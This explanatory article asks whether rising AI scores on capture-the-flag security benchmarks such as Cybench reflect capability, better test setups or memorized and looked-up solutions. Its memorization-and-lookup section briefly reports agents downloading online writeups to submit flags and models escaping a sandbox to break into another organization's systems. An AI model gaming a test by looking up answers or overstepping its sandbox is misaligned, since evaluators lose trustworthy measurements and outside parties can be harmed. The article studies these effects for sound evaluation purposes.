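# Better test setups or memorized solutions: explaining the rise in AI capture-the-flag scores

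## Capture-the-flag tests and three reasons scores rise

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer-security puzzle whose answer is a hidden string of text, the flag. The solver receives something with a weakness, such as an encrypted message, a program or a small website, and has to exploit the weakness to find the flag. Hackers have competed at such puzzles since the DEFCON conference of 1993, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). Teams work through a list of separate challenges in "jeopardy" competitions and attack one another's systems in "attack-defense" competitions. The public test sets for AI use the jeopardy kind, which suits automatic scoring because a program can check a flag by comparing two strings.

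After a competition, participants and organizers often publish writeups that explain how they solved a challenge and often include the flag. Writeups are a large part of how people learn the subject, but they also put the answers to old challenges on the open web, where anyone building or testing a language model may pick them up.

Language models have quickly become much better at these puzzles. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 40 challenges from professional competitions, and the best model solved seven. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all 40 on the first attempt, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

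### An easy challenge: Dynastic

Dynastic, one of those 40 challenges, comes from a 2024 competition run by the company HackTheBox. The fastest human team solved it in about nine minutes. This first-solve time is a common measure of a challenge's difficulty.

The solver gets two files. One, source.py, holds the program that encrypted the flag, and the other, output.txt, holds the scrambled result. Reading the program gives the trick away: each letter moves forward in the alphabet by its own position in the message, counting from zero and wrapping from Z back to A. Underscores and punctuation stay as they are but still take up a position. With A as 0 and Z as 25, the solver can undo the scrambling with one line of arithmetic:

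original letter = (scrambled letter − position) mod 26

The scrambled text begins DJF_CTA. Moving each letter back by its position, counting from 0, gives DID_YOU. For example, J moves back one to I, and F moves back two to D. The underscore stays the same but takes up position 3, so C moves back four, wrapping past A to Y. A few lines of Python recover the rest of the message. A public writeup titled *Dynastic* gives the same reasoning, with code, and identifies the scheme as a variant of the long-known Trithemius cipher.

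### How an agent attempts it

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt Dynastic, it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the memory and controls the loop in which the model runs commands and reads their results. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

In Cybench, the scaffold first sends the model a description of the task and a list of the files. The model replies with a comment on the last result, a plan, a thought, a log of what it has done and one action, usually a command. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, then feeds the output back, and the loop repeats. The standard scaffold keeps only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges in memory. A straightforward run on Dynastic is short: the model prints the two files, writes a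 decryption script, runs it and submits the flag.

Every test also needs a stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt of at most 15 rounds, which ended when the agent submitted an answer, right or wrong. In InterCode, another test set, an agent that submits a wrong flag may refine its approach or give up, according to *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

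Even such small details affect scores. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) noticed that under InterCode's default limit of ten turns, their agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. They raised the limit to 12, installed the software packages that the model kept trying to use, and let the agent see its full history.

Elicitation is the choice of scaffold, tools, retries and budget used to get performance out of a fixed model. An elicitation gain is the rise in score from changing any of these while the model's weights stay the same.

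### The public test sets

Three collections recur throughout this research.

- **InterCode-CTF**, which *InterCode* (2023) introduced, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's competition for high-school students. *Language Agents as Hackers*, a workshop paper of the same year, describes how its authors collected and verified the tasks by hand.
- **NYU CTF Bench** has 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual competition. They cover cryptography, forensics, program exploitation, reverse engineering, web security and a miscellaneous category.
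- **Cybench** has 40 challenges from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024, with first-solve times from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

The InterCode tasks are by far the easiest. Zhang and colleagues note that the tasks' own authors took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve them. Some of the tasks no longer work. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100, mostly because they relied on internet resources that had become unavailable, while *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded ten as faulty. Two percentage scores for "InterCode-CTF" may therefore be based on different sets of tasks.

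All three sets reuse challenges from past competitions. Cybench deliberately favored competitions with detailed, complete solutions and writeups, for a good reason: to prove that every task was solvable. As a result, the set leans toward well-documented challenges. Its main protection against memorization was the choice of recent challenges, which becomes less effective with every new generation of models.

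### Three causes of a rising score

Scores may rise because the model has become more capable, because the testers have improved their elicitation, or because exposure has grown. Exposure is how available a challenge's solution is to the model, in training or during the test.

Models' exposure to a test's solutions can grow even if the test stays the same. Dynastic was the only challenge in the set that all eight models tested by Zhang and colleagues solved. Six of those models had a stated knowledge cutoff, the date after which training data contains little or nothing, before the challenge came out in March 2024, so they are very unlikely to have remembered the answer. A model with a 2026 cutoff that solves Dynastic today would get the same score, but the result is harder to interpret because its training data may have included a solution.

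An early result hinted that memorization could matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding from NYU CTF Bench that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 CSAW finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which came after its training cutoff. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the set contains only 11 challenges from the 2022 finals and 19 from the 2023 finals, and the later ones may have been harder.

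The dispute over CTF scores is about whether they rise because of better elicitation or more exposure to solutions. Growth in models' underlying capability is a third reason. A study has to estimate this growth or hold capability constant, for instance by testing one fixed model under several conditions. Otherwise, capability growth confounds the comparison, because a new model tends to arrive with both a later knowledge cutoff and a better scaffold.

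Published results often give too little information to tell these explanations apart. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) write that a score depends jointly on the model, the scaffold, the elicitation budget, the choice of tasks and contamination, but that leaderboards usually publish only the model and the score. In their audit of 41 evaluation papers and releases from AI organizations, 13% of documents reported elicitation budgets. This figure is rough because their two coders often disagreed about how to classify a document. Angulo and colleagues also note that contamination researchers and elicitation researchers rarely cite one another, which may partly explain why few experiments test both explanations.

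### Memorization and lookup

Exposure can happen in two ways. Memorization is using all or part of a solution that the model absorbed in training. Lookup is finding an existing solution during the test, either online or in the test environment. Using a challenge newer than the model's knowledge cutoff rules out memorization, but the agent may still find a writeup on the web. Cutting the internet connection prevents web lookup but not memorization.

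Lookup is the easier of the two to observe because it leaves traces in the log. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs with an automated transcript reader and had people check the hits. It found three Cybench solves in which GPT-5 had used an online solution and one in which o3 had. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a writeup, searched it for "HTB", the opening of HackTheBox's flag format, and submitted the result. Agents had also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, which requires no internet access. Four web-assisted solves across 11 models is not many, although the automated reader may have missed some.

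Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into another organization's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

Memorization is harder to detect, and it comes in degrees. A model may have memorized the exact flag, or it may remember only which weakness a challenge contains, which tool worked, or where the relevant data is.

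Some evidence from Cybench counts against the extreme case, in which models have stored many of the flags verbatim. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, and that no guess was ever right. If the models had stored many flags, some guesses would probably have succeeded. The evidence is indirect, since the agents mostly built their guesses from words and clues in the prompt, and it covers models only up to GPT-5.

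The evidence from InterCode-CTF is more mixed. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent using GPT-3.5-Turbo got stuck and offered flags that belonged to other tasks. They then told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine tasks right. Seven of the nine took only one or two turns, which the researchers took to mean the tasks were easy. An agent that had memorized the flags could also finish that quickly, so the test does little to show which explanation is correct.

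In another, more telling run, an agent working on task 16 fetched its data from a web address that belonged to task 54 and returned the flag for task 54. It had apparently memorized part of one challenge and applied it to another. The researchers concluded that part of the test set had probably been in the training data, but said they still believed their elicitation gains were genuine. The experiment does not measure how much of the gain each explanation accounts for.

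Partial recall also helps some models more than others. Robust CBC, the hardest challenge in Cybench, requires a length extension attack. In 2024, none of the eight models could carry out the attack, even with guidance that pointed to it. A half-remembered writeup would have helped them little, but a model that can already carry out such an attack might need only the hint.

### Where skill ends

Much of what a model learns from writeups is ordinary education. Human competitors also study old solutions, and nobody thinks less of their results. A model that has learned to reverse a position-based letter shift can solve Dynastic and would still solve it if the message were changed, while a model that has only stored the flag would fail on the new message. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets the system reach the score without using the capability the score is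 supposed to show.

The rule is clear in extreme cases but disputed in the cases between them. A new challenge may follow a template so common in the training data that the model can fill in the solution without working anything out. Angulo and colleagues count this as a kind of contamination. They propose to test for it by changing names, numbers and other surface details and seeing whether the score falls, though they set no universal threshold for an acceptable fall.

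Recognizing familiar patterns is arguably a large part of expertise, and the same mistakes recur in real software too. Some researchers now train agents on simulated runs reconstructed from public CTF writeups. Whether the resulting improvement reflects skill or exposure depends heavily on whether those writeups cover the test challenges.

### What the answer changes

Governments and AI companies use CTF results as a proxy for what an attacker could do to real systems with a model. Most elicitation gains should carry over to new targets, because an attacker can copy a good scaffold, install the same tools and pay for more attempts. Some will not, because a change like two extra turns to submit a flag helps only in a competition. A recalled flag doesn't carry over to any other target. Lookup is harder to classify. Real attackers do search the web and read up on known vulnerabilities, but they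 will not normally find a complete solution for the particular system they are attacking.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while exposure makes it look more dangerous than it is. Turtayev and colleagues believed that weak elicitation had led earlier studies of InterCode-CTF to underestimate models. If a score doubles between two reports because of better elicitation, the earlier assessment was too reassuring, and other models tested with the old setup may need retesting. If the score doubles because of exposure, the earlier assessment may still be about right, and the evaluators need new challenges.

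## What the published Cybench scores show

Many of the Cybench scores published since 2025 come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic has reported Cybench results for successive Claude models, so its scores are the easiest to follow over time.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured a Cybench score of 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 15 of 34 challenges at least once. Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gave a score above 80%. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, gives a perfect score on 35 challenges.

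| Model | Year | Challenges kept | Score | What the score counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 40 | 17.5% | One attempt | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 34 | 44% (15 solved) | Solved at least once, number of attempts not specified | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 39 | 56% (22 solved, each model) | At least one success in 30 attempts | Anthropic |
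| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 37 | Over 80% | At least one success in 30 attempts | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 39 | 82% | Average single attempt | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 37 | 93% | Average single attempt | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 37 | 90% | Average single attempt | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 35 | 100% | Average single attempt, from ten trials | *Section 3* |

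In February 2026 Anthropic called Cybench saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts and came close to solving all of them every time. It said the same of Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it called the test "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" (quoted in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). AI World's report that Mythos Preview solved all 40 challenges seems to overstate the coverage, since Anthropic ran only 35.

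A test near its maximum score has little room to show further improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which helped obscure how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. When Anthropic later summarized Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber results, it named four other tests.

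### What the cards leave out

In its system cards from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic says the agent works in Kali Linux, as in the original study, with a code editor and a terminal tool that can manage several sessions at once. In the cyber chapters, Anthropic doesn't give the token budget (the total text the model may read and write in one attempt) for Cybench or list a model's knowledge cutoff beside its score. It also doesn't specify whether the model used extended thinking, a phase of written reasoning before it acts, or whether the agent could reach the internet. Internet access matters because agents have sometimes found solutions online during Cybench runs.

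The number of challenges also varies. Anthropic left out between one and six of the 40, mostly citing infrastructure and time constraints, and didn't name them. Claude Opus 4.5 has three different single-attempt scores in Anthropic's documents, each on a different number of challenges. Anthropic first reported 82% on 39 challenges, then 79% on 37 in the Opus 4.6 card, and 89% on 35 in the Mythos Preview card, according to *Section 3*.

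Removing two challenges isn't enough to explain the last jump. If Anthropic had only dropped two challenges that the model never solved, its average would have risen from 79% on 37 challenges to about 84% on 35. Something else probably changed between February and April 2026, perhaps the choice of challenges or the software used to run them. The model had the same name throughout, so a ten-point difference between two cards need not mean that the model improved.

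### How much the number of attempts matters

Testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a challenge. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a challenge one time in ten, its score on that challenge is 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30.

According to Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, OpenAI scores CTF challenges in its GPT-5 series system cards as pass@12 from 16 runs. Testers usually calculate this as the chance that 12 runs drawn at random from the 16 include at least one success. A challenge that the model solved in only one run then gets 75% of full credit, because that run has a 12-in-16 chance of being drawn, and a challenge solved in two runs gets 95%.

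Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored over 80% with 30 attempts, but Anthropic later gave its single-attempt average as 60%. A chart of the headline scores over time would therefore switch from single attempts in 2024 to the best of many attempts in 2025, then back to single attempts with Opus 4.5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores differ even more. On a leaderboard that Princeton University hosts for Zhang and colleagues' test set, it solved 17.5% of the 40 challenges, averaged over two runs. In Anthropic's test, it solved 15 of 34. The six missing challenges cannot account for the difference, because 15 solved challenges would be 37.5% of the full set even if the model had failed all six.

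The Princeton figure is the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in 2024. Comparing only the headline numbers gives a rise from 17.5% to 44% between the two models, but using the leaderboard score for the newer model gives no rise. Most of this first increase in the series therefore seems to come from the test conditions. Extra attempts are the obvious explanation, although Anthropic also used different tools and tested a variant of the model without the usual safety training.

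### The case for a small, fixed budget

Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics builds its own security models, argues that these numbers are not comparable. Success rises with the attempts, reasoning, turns and context that a tester allows, so a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". A best-of-k score with extended thinking, for example, should not be plotted alongside a single-attempt score under a fixed budget. Mayoral-Vilches also objects that the cards omit the information outsiders would need to reconstruct the tests.

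The alternative protocol uses a mode that Zhang and colleagues built into Cybench, which divides the 40 challenges into 171 subtasks. In one web challenge, for instance, the agent must name the file that contains the login details, find the file with the faulty security check, identify the fault and eventually recover the flag. The conditions are deliberately tight:

- one attempt at each subtask, with at most five steps
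- 200,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output
- no extended thinking
- the original Cybench scaffold for every model, which reveals the correct answer after each subtask

Under these rules, Alias Robotics' four-billion-parameter model solved 21.1% of the subtasks, compared with 7.6% for the open model the company built it from. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%, even though earlier Claude models had saturated the full challenges.

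The Opus 5.5 figure is probably not a good measure of what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues reported a higher subtask score, 43.9%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the newer model is very unlikely to be worse at hacking. Part of the difference may come from how the scores were calculated. The 2024 score averages the fraction of subtasks solved in each challenge, while Mayoral-Vilches gives all 171 subtasks equal weight. The five-step limit, refusals or a poor fit between a new model and an old scaffold might also have lowered Opus 5.5's score. Scores can also change with how the software picks out answers, which gave another model, Kolibri-1, either four or nine solved subtasks on the same transcripts.

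A fixed budget makes results easier to reproduce, but any given budget suits some models better than others. Mayoral-Vilches calls the scores floors, which seems right, but also claims that the gap between a model's best-of-k score and its fixed-budget score is "exactly" the effect of extra computation during the test. That seems too strong, because under these protocols the gap also includes the effects of moving from whole challenges to guided subtasks and of any change in scaffold.

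Mayoral-Vilches accepts best-of-k scores as legitimate upper bounds for risk assessment. Developers have good reason to report them, because an attacker can run an agent 30 times, needs only one success and can usually tell when a run has worked. However, Anthropic notes in its discussion of network challenges that success after many attempts may not directly help novices who need the agent to work on its own.

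"Upper bound" is also too strong a term, because someone with a larger budget or a better scaffold might well beat a published pass@30 score. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that looser token limits, better scaffolding and repeated trials may together amount to "a sizable overhang", meaning performance that existing tests fail to capture.

### When solutions became available

Neither kind of score controls for whether a model saw the solutions during training. Zhang and colleagues list the release dates of the four competitions, which roughly indicate when solutions could first have entered training data.

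| Competition | Challenges in Cybench | Release | Running total by the last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKCert | 2 | February 2023 | 2 |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | October 2022 to August 2023 | 14 |
| Glacier | 9 | November 2023 | 23 |
| HackTheBox | 17 | March 2024 | 40 |

A model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 could have seen solutions to at most 23 of the challenges. For the 2024 results, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the challenges that models solved were newer than the models' training data, except in the case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The series starts with that model, so exposure to solutions was already a concern for its first score.

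Cybench then became a source of solutions. Zhang and colleagues published their code and data in August 2024, and their launch page walks through one challenge in full, including the flag. They could say at the time that no model had trained on the subtasks, apart from the flags, because they had just written them, but later models may have.

The exact training cutoffs matter less for recent models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, 11 months after the HackTheBox competition, so its training data could have included material on all 40 challenges if it ran to within about ten months of the release. Opus 4.6 came out almost two years after the competition, so its training data would have to be unusually old to predate the solutions. Even so, an available solution may have been missing from the training data, or the model may not have retained enough of it to use.

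Filtering the training data can reduce this exposure, but it is hard to filter out everything. Mayoral-Vilches excluded Cybench from the company's own training data and checked for overlap by task name. That check could miss a writeup that doesn't use the name, and it doesn't cover what the underlying open model had learned earlier. The rise from 7.6% to 21.1% happened under one fixed budget, so better elicitation is an unlikely explanation. Some of the rise could still come from exposure, alongside real skill.

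Anthropic answered similar doubts about InterCode-CTF in *Strategic warning for AI risk*, where it said it was confident that Claude's improvement was real because it had written additional challenges that would not be in the training data. Its cards also report private challenges alongside Cybench, but Anthropic designed these to be substantially harder than public ones, so a lower score on them would not by itself point to memorization.

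### Why the series cannot apportion the rise

Performance on Cybench clearly rose. Repeated attempts can't explain the increase, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the challenges in one attempt and Opus 4.6 averaged 93% per attempt. Choosing easier challenges can't explain it either, because Opus 4.6 would have averaged 86% over the full set even if it had failed all three challenges that Anthropic left out.

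But the conditions for a single attempt differed between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic gave its agent better tools than Zhang and colleagues had used and replaced their 15-round limit with a budget it did not state. Over the same period, the models changed and the solutions had more time to spread. It is impossible to tell from one total how much each change contributed, and the developers' explanations don't resolve this question. Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's progress to better general coding and agentic reasoning, together with targeted security training, but the scores alone are not enough to separate those effects from exposure to the solutions.

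The most useful comparison is in the Opus 4.6 system card, which gives single-attempt averages of 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not spell out whether it ran all three under the same conditions. If it did, better test setups explain little of this rise. The solutions had been public for well over a year before any of the three models came out, so their first appearance online can't be the cause.

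This makes greater capability a plausible explanation for the later part of the series. It doesn't rule out memorization, because writeups may have appeared more often in the newer models' training data, or those models may have memorized more of that data. To tell these explanations apart in a new model, a tester needs challenges whose solutions cannot have been in the model's training data, and Cybench no longer has any.

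## Why the two effects cannot simply be subtracted

Subtraction can divide a rise in score among its causes only if each cause adds the same number of points regardless of the others. In that case, if a score rises by 40 points and a better scaffold is worth 15, the other 25 must come from exposure and better models. CTF scores usually don't behave that way, because a model that has partly memorized a solution may gain much more from extra attempts than a model never exposed to it.

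### A small causal model

Let P(m, e, x) be the chance that an agent solves a particular challenge. It depends on the model's capability m, the elicitation e and the exposure x, which is 1 if the model trained on a solution and 0 if it did not. The effect of each cause is the change in P when that cause changes and the other two stay fixed:

- capability: P(new, e, x) − P(old, e, x)
- elicitation: P(m, strong, x) − P(m, weak, x)
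- exposure: P(m, e, 1) − P(m, e, 0)

Each of these effects varies in size. Exposure, for instance, may have a small effect when elicitation is weak and a large one when it is strong.

The effect of exposure also cannot be observed directly, because a model has either trained on a solution or it has not. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorization as the difference between how well a model predicts a text it trained on and how well it would have predicted that text without training on it. For a CTF challenge, measuring this difference would require an equally capable model whose training data never included the writeup.

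Experimenters who control a model's training can get close to this comparison. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) trained two copies of a model, each on the secret answers to a different half of a set of programming tasks, so that for every task one copy had been trained on the answer and the other had not. Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a finished commercial model.

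Internet access complicates the model because it is part of the elicitation but also lets the agent look up solutions. The rest of the argument therefore assumes that the agent is offline and that exposure to solutions happens only in training.

### Four cells, rarely all observed

With the model's capability fixed, there are four possible scores:

| | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
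| Unexposed | A | B |
| Exposed | C | D |

Elicitation alone is worth B − A, and exposure alone is worth C − A. The interaction is whatever the two together add beyond the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = (D − A) − (B − A) − (C − A) = D − C − B + A

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives this definition, which is standard in epidemiology, for pairs of causes such as smoking and asbestos. If the interaction is zero, simple subtraction works.

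Most studies fill in only part of the table. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* varied the number of attempts and rounds on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. All three are public, so the results fill in C and D at best, since the model may not have absorbed the published solutions. Testing a well-equipped agent on private challenges gives B, but testers have little reason to run a deliberately weak agent on them too, so A is often missing. A published series of scores typically ends at D, but it may start at A, at C or somewhere between them, and the model changes along the way.

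Even a study with all four cells usually has to use different challenges in the two rows, because a given model can't be both exposed and unexposed to the same challenge. Singh points out that the exposed examples may also differ in difficulty, format or popularity.

### Scoring repeated attempts

Retries are the easiest kind of elicitation to put into the model, because the formula for k independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, gives their effect directly:

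P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p, so they estimate the score from a limited number of runs, as with OpenAI's pass@12 from 16 runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual estimator for a challenge with c successes in n runs:

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

Here choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no success. The tester then averages the result over all the challenges.

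Chen and colleagues show that simply putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula gives a biased estimate. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so random errors in the estimate of p lower the result on average. With one success in 16 runs and k = 12, this method gives 54% instead of 75%.

The independent-attempts formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it does not apply to methods where the agent learns from its failures. In one method in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, for example, the model rewrites its own prompt after each failed attempt. The formula also has to be applied to each challenge separately. An agent that always solves half the challenges and never solves the others scores 50% however often it tries, but putting an average p of 50% into the formula gives almost 100% after 30 attempts.

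### A worked example

Suppose exposure raises an agent's chance of solving a challenge from 1% to 5% per attempt, and the weak setup allows one attempt while the strong setup allows 30.

| | One attempt | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | A = 1.0% | B = 26.0% |
| Exposed | C = 5.0% | D = 78.5% |

The same exposure adds 4 points with one attempt and about 52 points with 30 attempts. The score rises by 77.5 points from A to D, of which about 25 come from retries alone, 4 from exposure alone and 48.5 from the interaction between them. More than half of the rise therefore required both causes.

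It isn't obvious how to divide those 48.5 points between exposure and retries. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, compares the problem to asking how much of the pleasure of instant coffee comes from the powder and how much from the water. A step-by-step calculation assigns the whole interaction to whichever factor changes last. Changing exposure first assigns 4 points to exposure and 73.5 to retries, while changing retries first assigns 25 points to retries and 52.5 to exposure.

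Which factor the interaction is assigned to can change a study's conclusion. In Naszodi's data on Romanian couples between 1977 and 1992, counting the interaction as part of the effect of changing preferences switched that estimated effect from negative to positive. Naszodi recommends reporting the interaction separately.

A common compromise is to average over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value. There is no theoretical reason to prefer any one order, as *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes, so averaging at least avoids an arbitrary choice. In the example, it gives about 49 points to retries and 28 to exposure. But the 28 points are halfway between the effects of exposure on the two tests, 4 and 52.5, and match neither. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) raises a similar objection, that averaging hides differences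 a researcher may want to see.

### The answer depends on the scale

The interaction also depends on how the tester measures success. Taking logarithms of the formula for repeated attempts gives:

−ln(1 − P) = k × (−ln(1 − p))

ln(−ln(1 − P)) = ln k + ln(−ln(1 − p))

On this scale, the number of attempts and the chance per attempt are separate terms that add together, so the interaction is exactly zero. Going from one attempt to 30 always adds ln 30, or 3.40 units. Exposure always adds 1.63 units, whether the agent gets one attempt or 30.

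In the example, exposure has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by about 5.1. An unexposed agent would need about 153 attempts to match the exposed agent's 78.5% after 30. This multiplier stays the same at any number of attempts, even though the gap in percentage points changes.

The same four scores therefore support very different claims about exposure:

| How to divide the rise | Retries | Exposure | Exposure's share |
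|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure changes first | 73.5 points | 4.0 points | 5% |
| Retries change first | 25.0 points | 52.5 points | 68% |
| Average of the two orders | 49.3 points | 28.3 points | 36% |
| Scale ln(−ln(1 − P)) | 3.40 units | 1.63 units | 32% |

More data would not settle the disagreement, since the example has no measurement error. The share due to memorization has no definite value until someone chooses a scale and, if the two effects interact on that scale, a rule for dividing the interaction between them.

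This problem is familiar from medicine. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate increases, so the interaction is positive in percentage points. But smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If the effects multiplied, the two together would multiply the risk by about 53. The actual factor was 41, so the interaction is negative on a ratio scale. Whenever both causes have an effect, there is an interaction on at least one of these two scales.

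No single scale removes the interaction for every kind of elicitation. Suppose an agent has to find a weakness and then exploit it, with a 10% chance at each step, for an overall chance of 1%. A remembered writeup raises the chance of finding the weakness to 50%, and a better tool raises the chance of exploiting it to 60%. The overall chance is 5% with the writeup, 6% with the tool and 30% with both, which is an interaction of 20 points. Here the effects multiply, so the interaction disappears on the ratio scale but not on the scale that removed it for retries.

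The right scale depends on the question. VanderWeele and Knol argue for using differences in risk when deciding whom to treat, because they give the number of people a treatment would help. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know how many fewer challenges an agent would solve without exposure needs the difference in percentage points at a stated level of elicitation, which in the example is 52.5 points at 30 attempts. Someone who wants to know how many attempts exposure saves needs the factor of 5.1. Both questions have clear answers, unlike the question of how much of the total rise is due to memorization.

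### How elicitation draws out memory

In the worked example, retries give the agent more chances to use what it remembers, without improving its memory. A model might remember that a challenge involves a length extension attack but get the details wrong on most attempts. This partial memory seldom produces a flag in a single attempt, but over 30 attempts one version may well work, and the scoring program only needs one correct flag.

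Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) observed this directly with ordinary text in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave models the first 50 tokens of emails from their training data and checked whether the models produced the next 50 exactly. When Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced 1.3% of the emails. With a very large number of random attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For emails the model had never seen, the rate stayed below 1% even with retries. They also confirmed on a sample of 250 texts that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts how often repeated attempts recover a text.

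The gain from retries was larger for a bigger model, Pythia 12B, which went from 3.07% to 16.07%. Lesci and colleagues similarly found that larger models memorize more strongly and for longer. If this also holds for CTF writeups, capability and exposure interact too, and the same public solutions may inflate a new model's score more than an old one's.

Some changes in elicitation suppress memorized solutions instead of bringing them out. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test and then changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little exposure to the test, but cut the scores of heavily exposed models by up to a factor of 40. A small random deviation can derail a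 memorized solution, especially a long one.

This matters for retries because testers often raise the temperature to vary the attempts. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100. Adding attempts and raising the temperature gives the model more chances to recall a solution but may make recall less likely on each attempt. The net effect on a CTF score is hard to predict, particularly since a flag is short and a working exploit may be long.

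### Ceilings and floors

A score can't go above 100%, which eventually hides the effect of exposure. In the worked example, the gap between the exposed and unexposed agents grows to 54 points at about 40 attempts, then shrinks to 5 points by 300 attempts as the unexposed agent catches up. A tester who saw only the scores at 300 attempts might conclude that exposure hardly mattered.

The ceiling can hide an elicitation gain too. If exposure already lets an agent solve a challenge 95% of the time, a better scaffold can add at most 5 points, even if it would add 40 on an unfamiliar challenge. So on a saturated test like Cybench, a small difference between conditions is weak evidence that a cause has little effect. Very hard challenges can hide the effect of exposure, because an agent that can't carry out the required attack will score zero with or without a remembered hint.

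### Difference-in-differences

Economists often face a similar problem when a policy affects one group while other conditions change for everyone. They address it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

For CTF scores, a tester could run an old agent and a new agent on two sets of challenges. The writeups for the public set came out after the old model's knowledge cutoff and before the new one's. The private set has no published solutions. The rise on the public set has two parts:

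public rise = rise without exposure + effect of exposure

Nobody can observe the rise without exposure. If the private set would have shown the same rise, its score can stand in for the missing one:

effect of exposure = (public new − public old) − (private new − private old)

The subtraction removes capability growth and elicitation gains together. In the worked example, it gives (78.5 − 1.0) − (26.0 − 1.0) = 52.5 points. This is D − B, the effect of exposure with 30 attempts, so it includes the whole interaction.

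A tester can also keep one model that has already seen the public solutions and change only the elicitation. The calculation is then (D − C) − (B − A) = 48.5 points, which is the interaction alone, or how much exposure inflates the elicitation gain. A result of zero would not rule out memorization, because exposure could add the same number of points under both setups.

Lesci and colleagues used the method to measure memorization in the Pythia models. They compared how well a model predicted a batch of text before and after training on it, then subtracted the change for text that was never in the training data. Their estimate requires that, without training on the batch, predictions for both groups of text would have changed by the same amount, and that training had no effect before it happened. A CTF comparison breaks the second condition if the old model had already seen some of the solutions,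 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have with Cybench. This would usually make the estimated effect of exposure too small.

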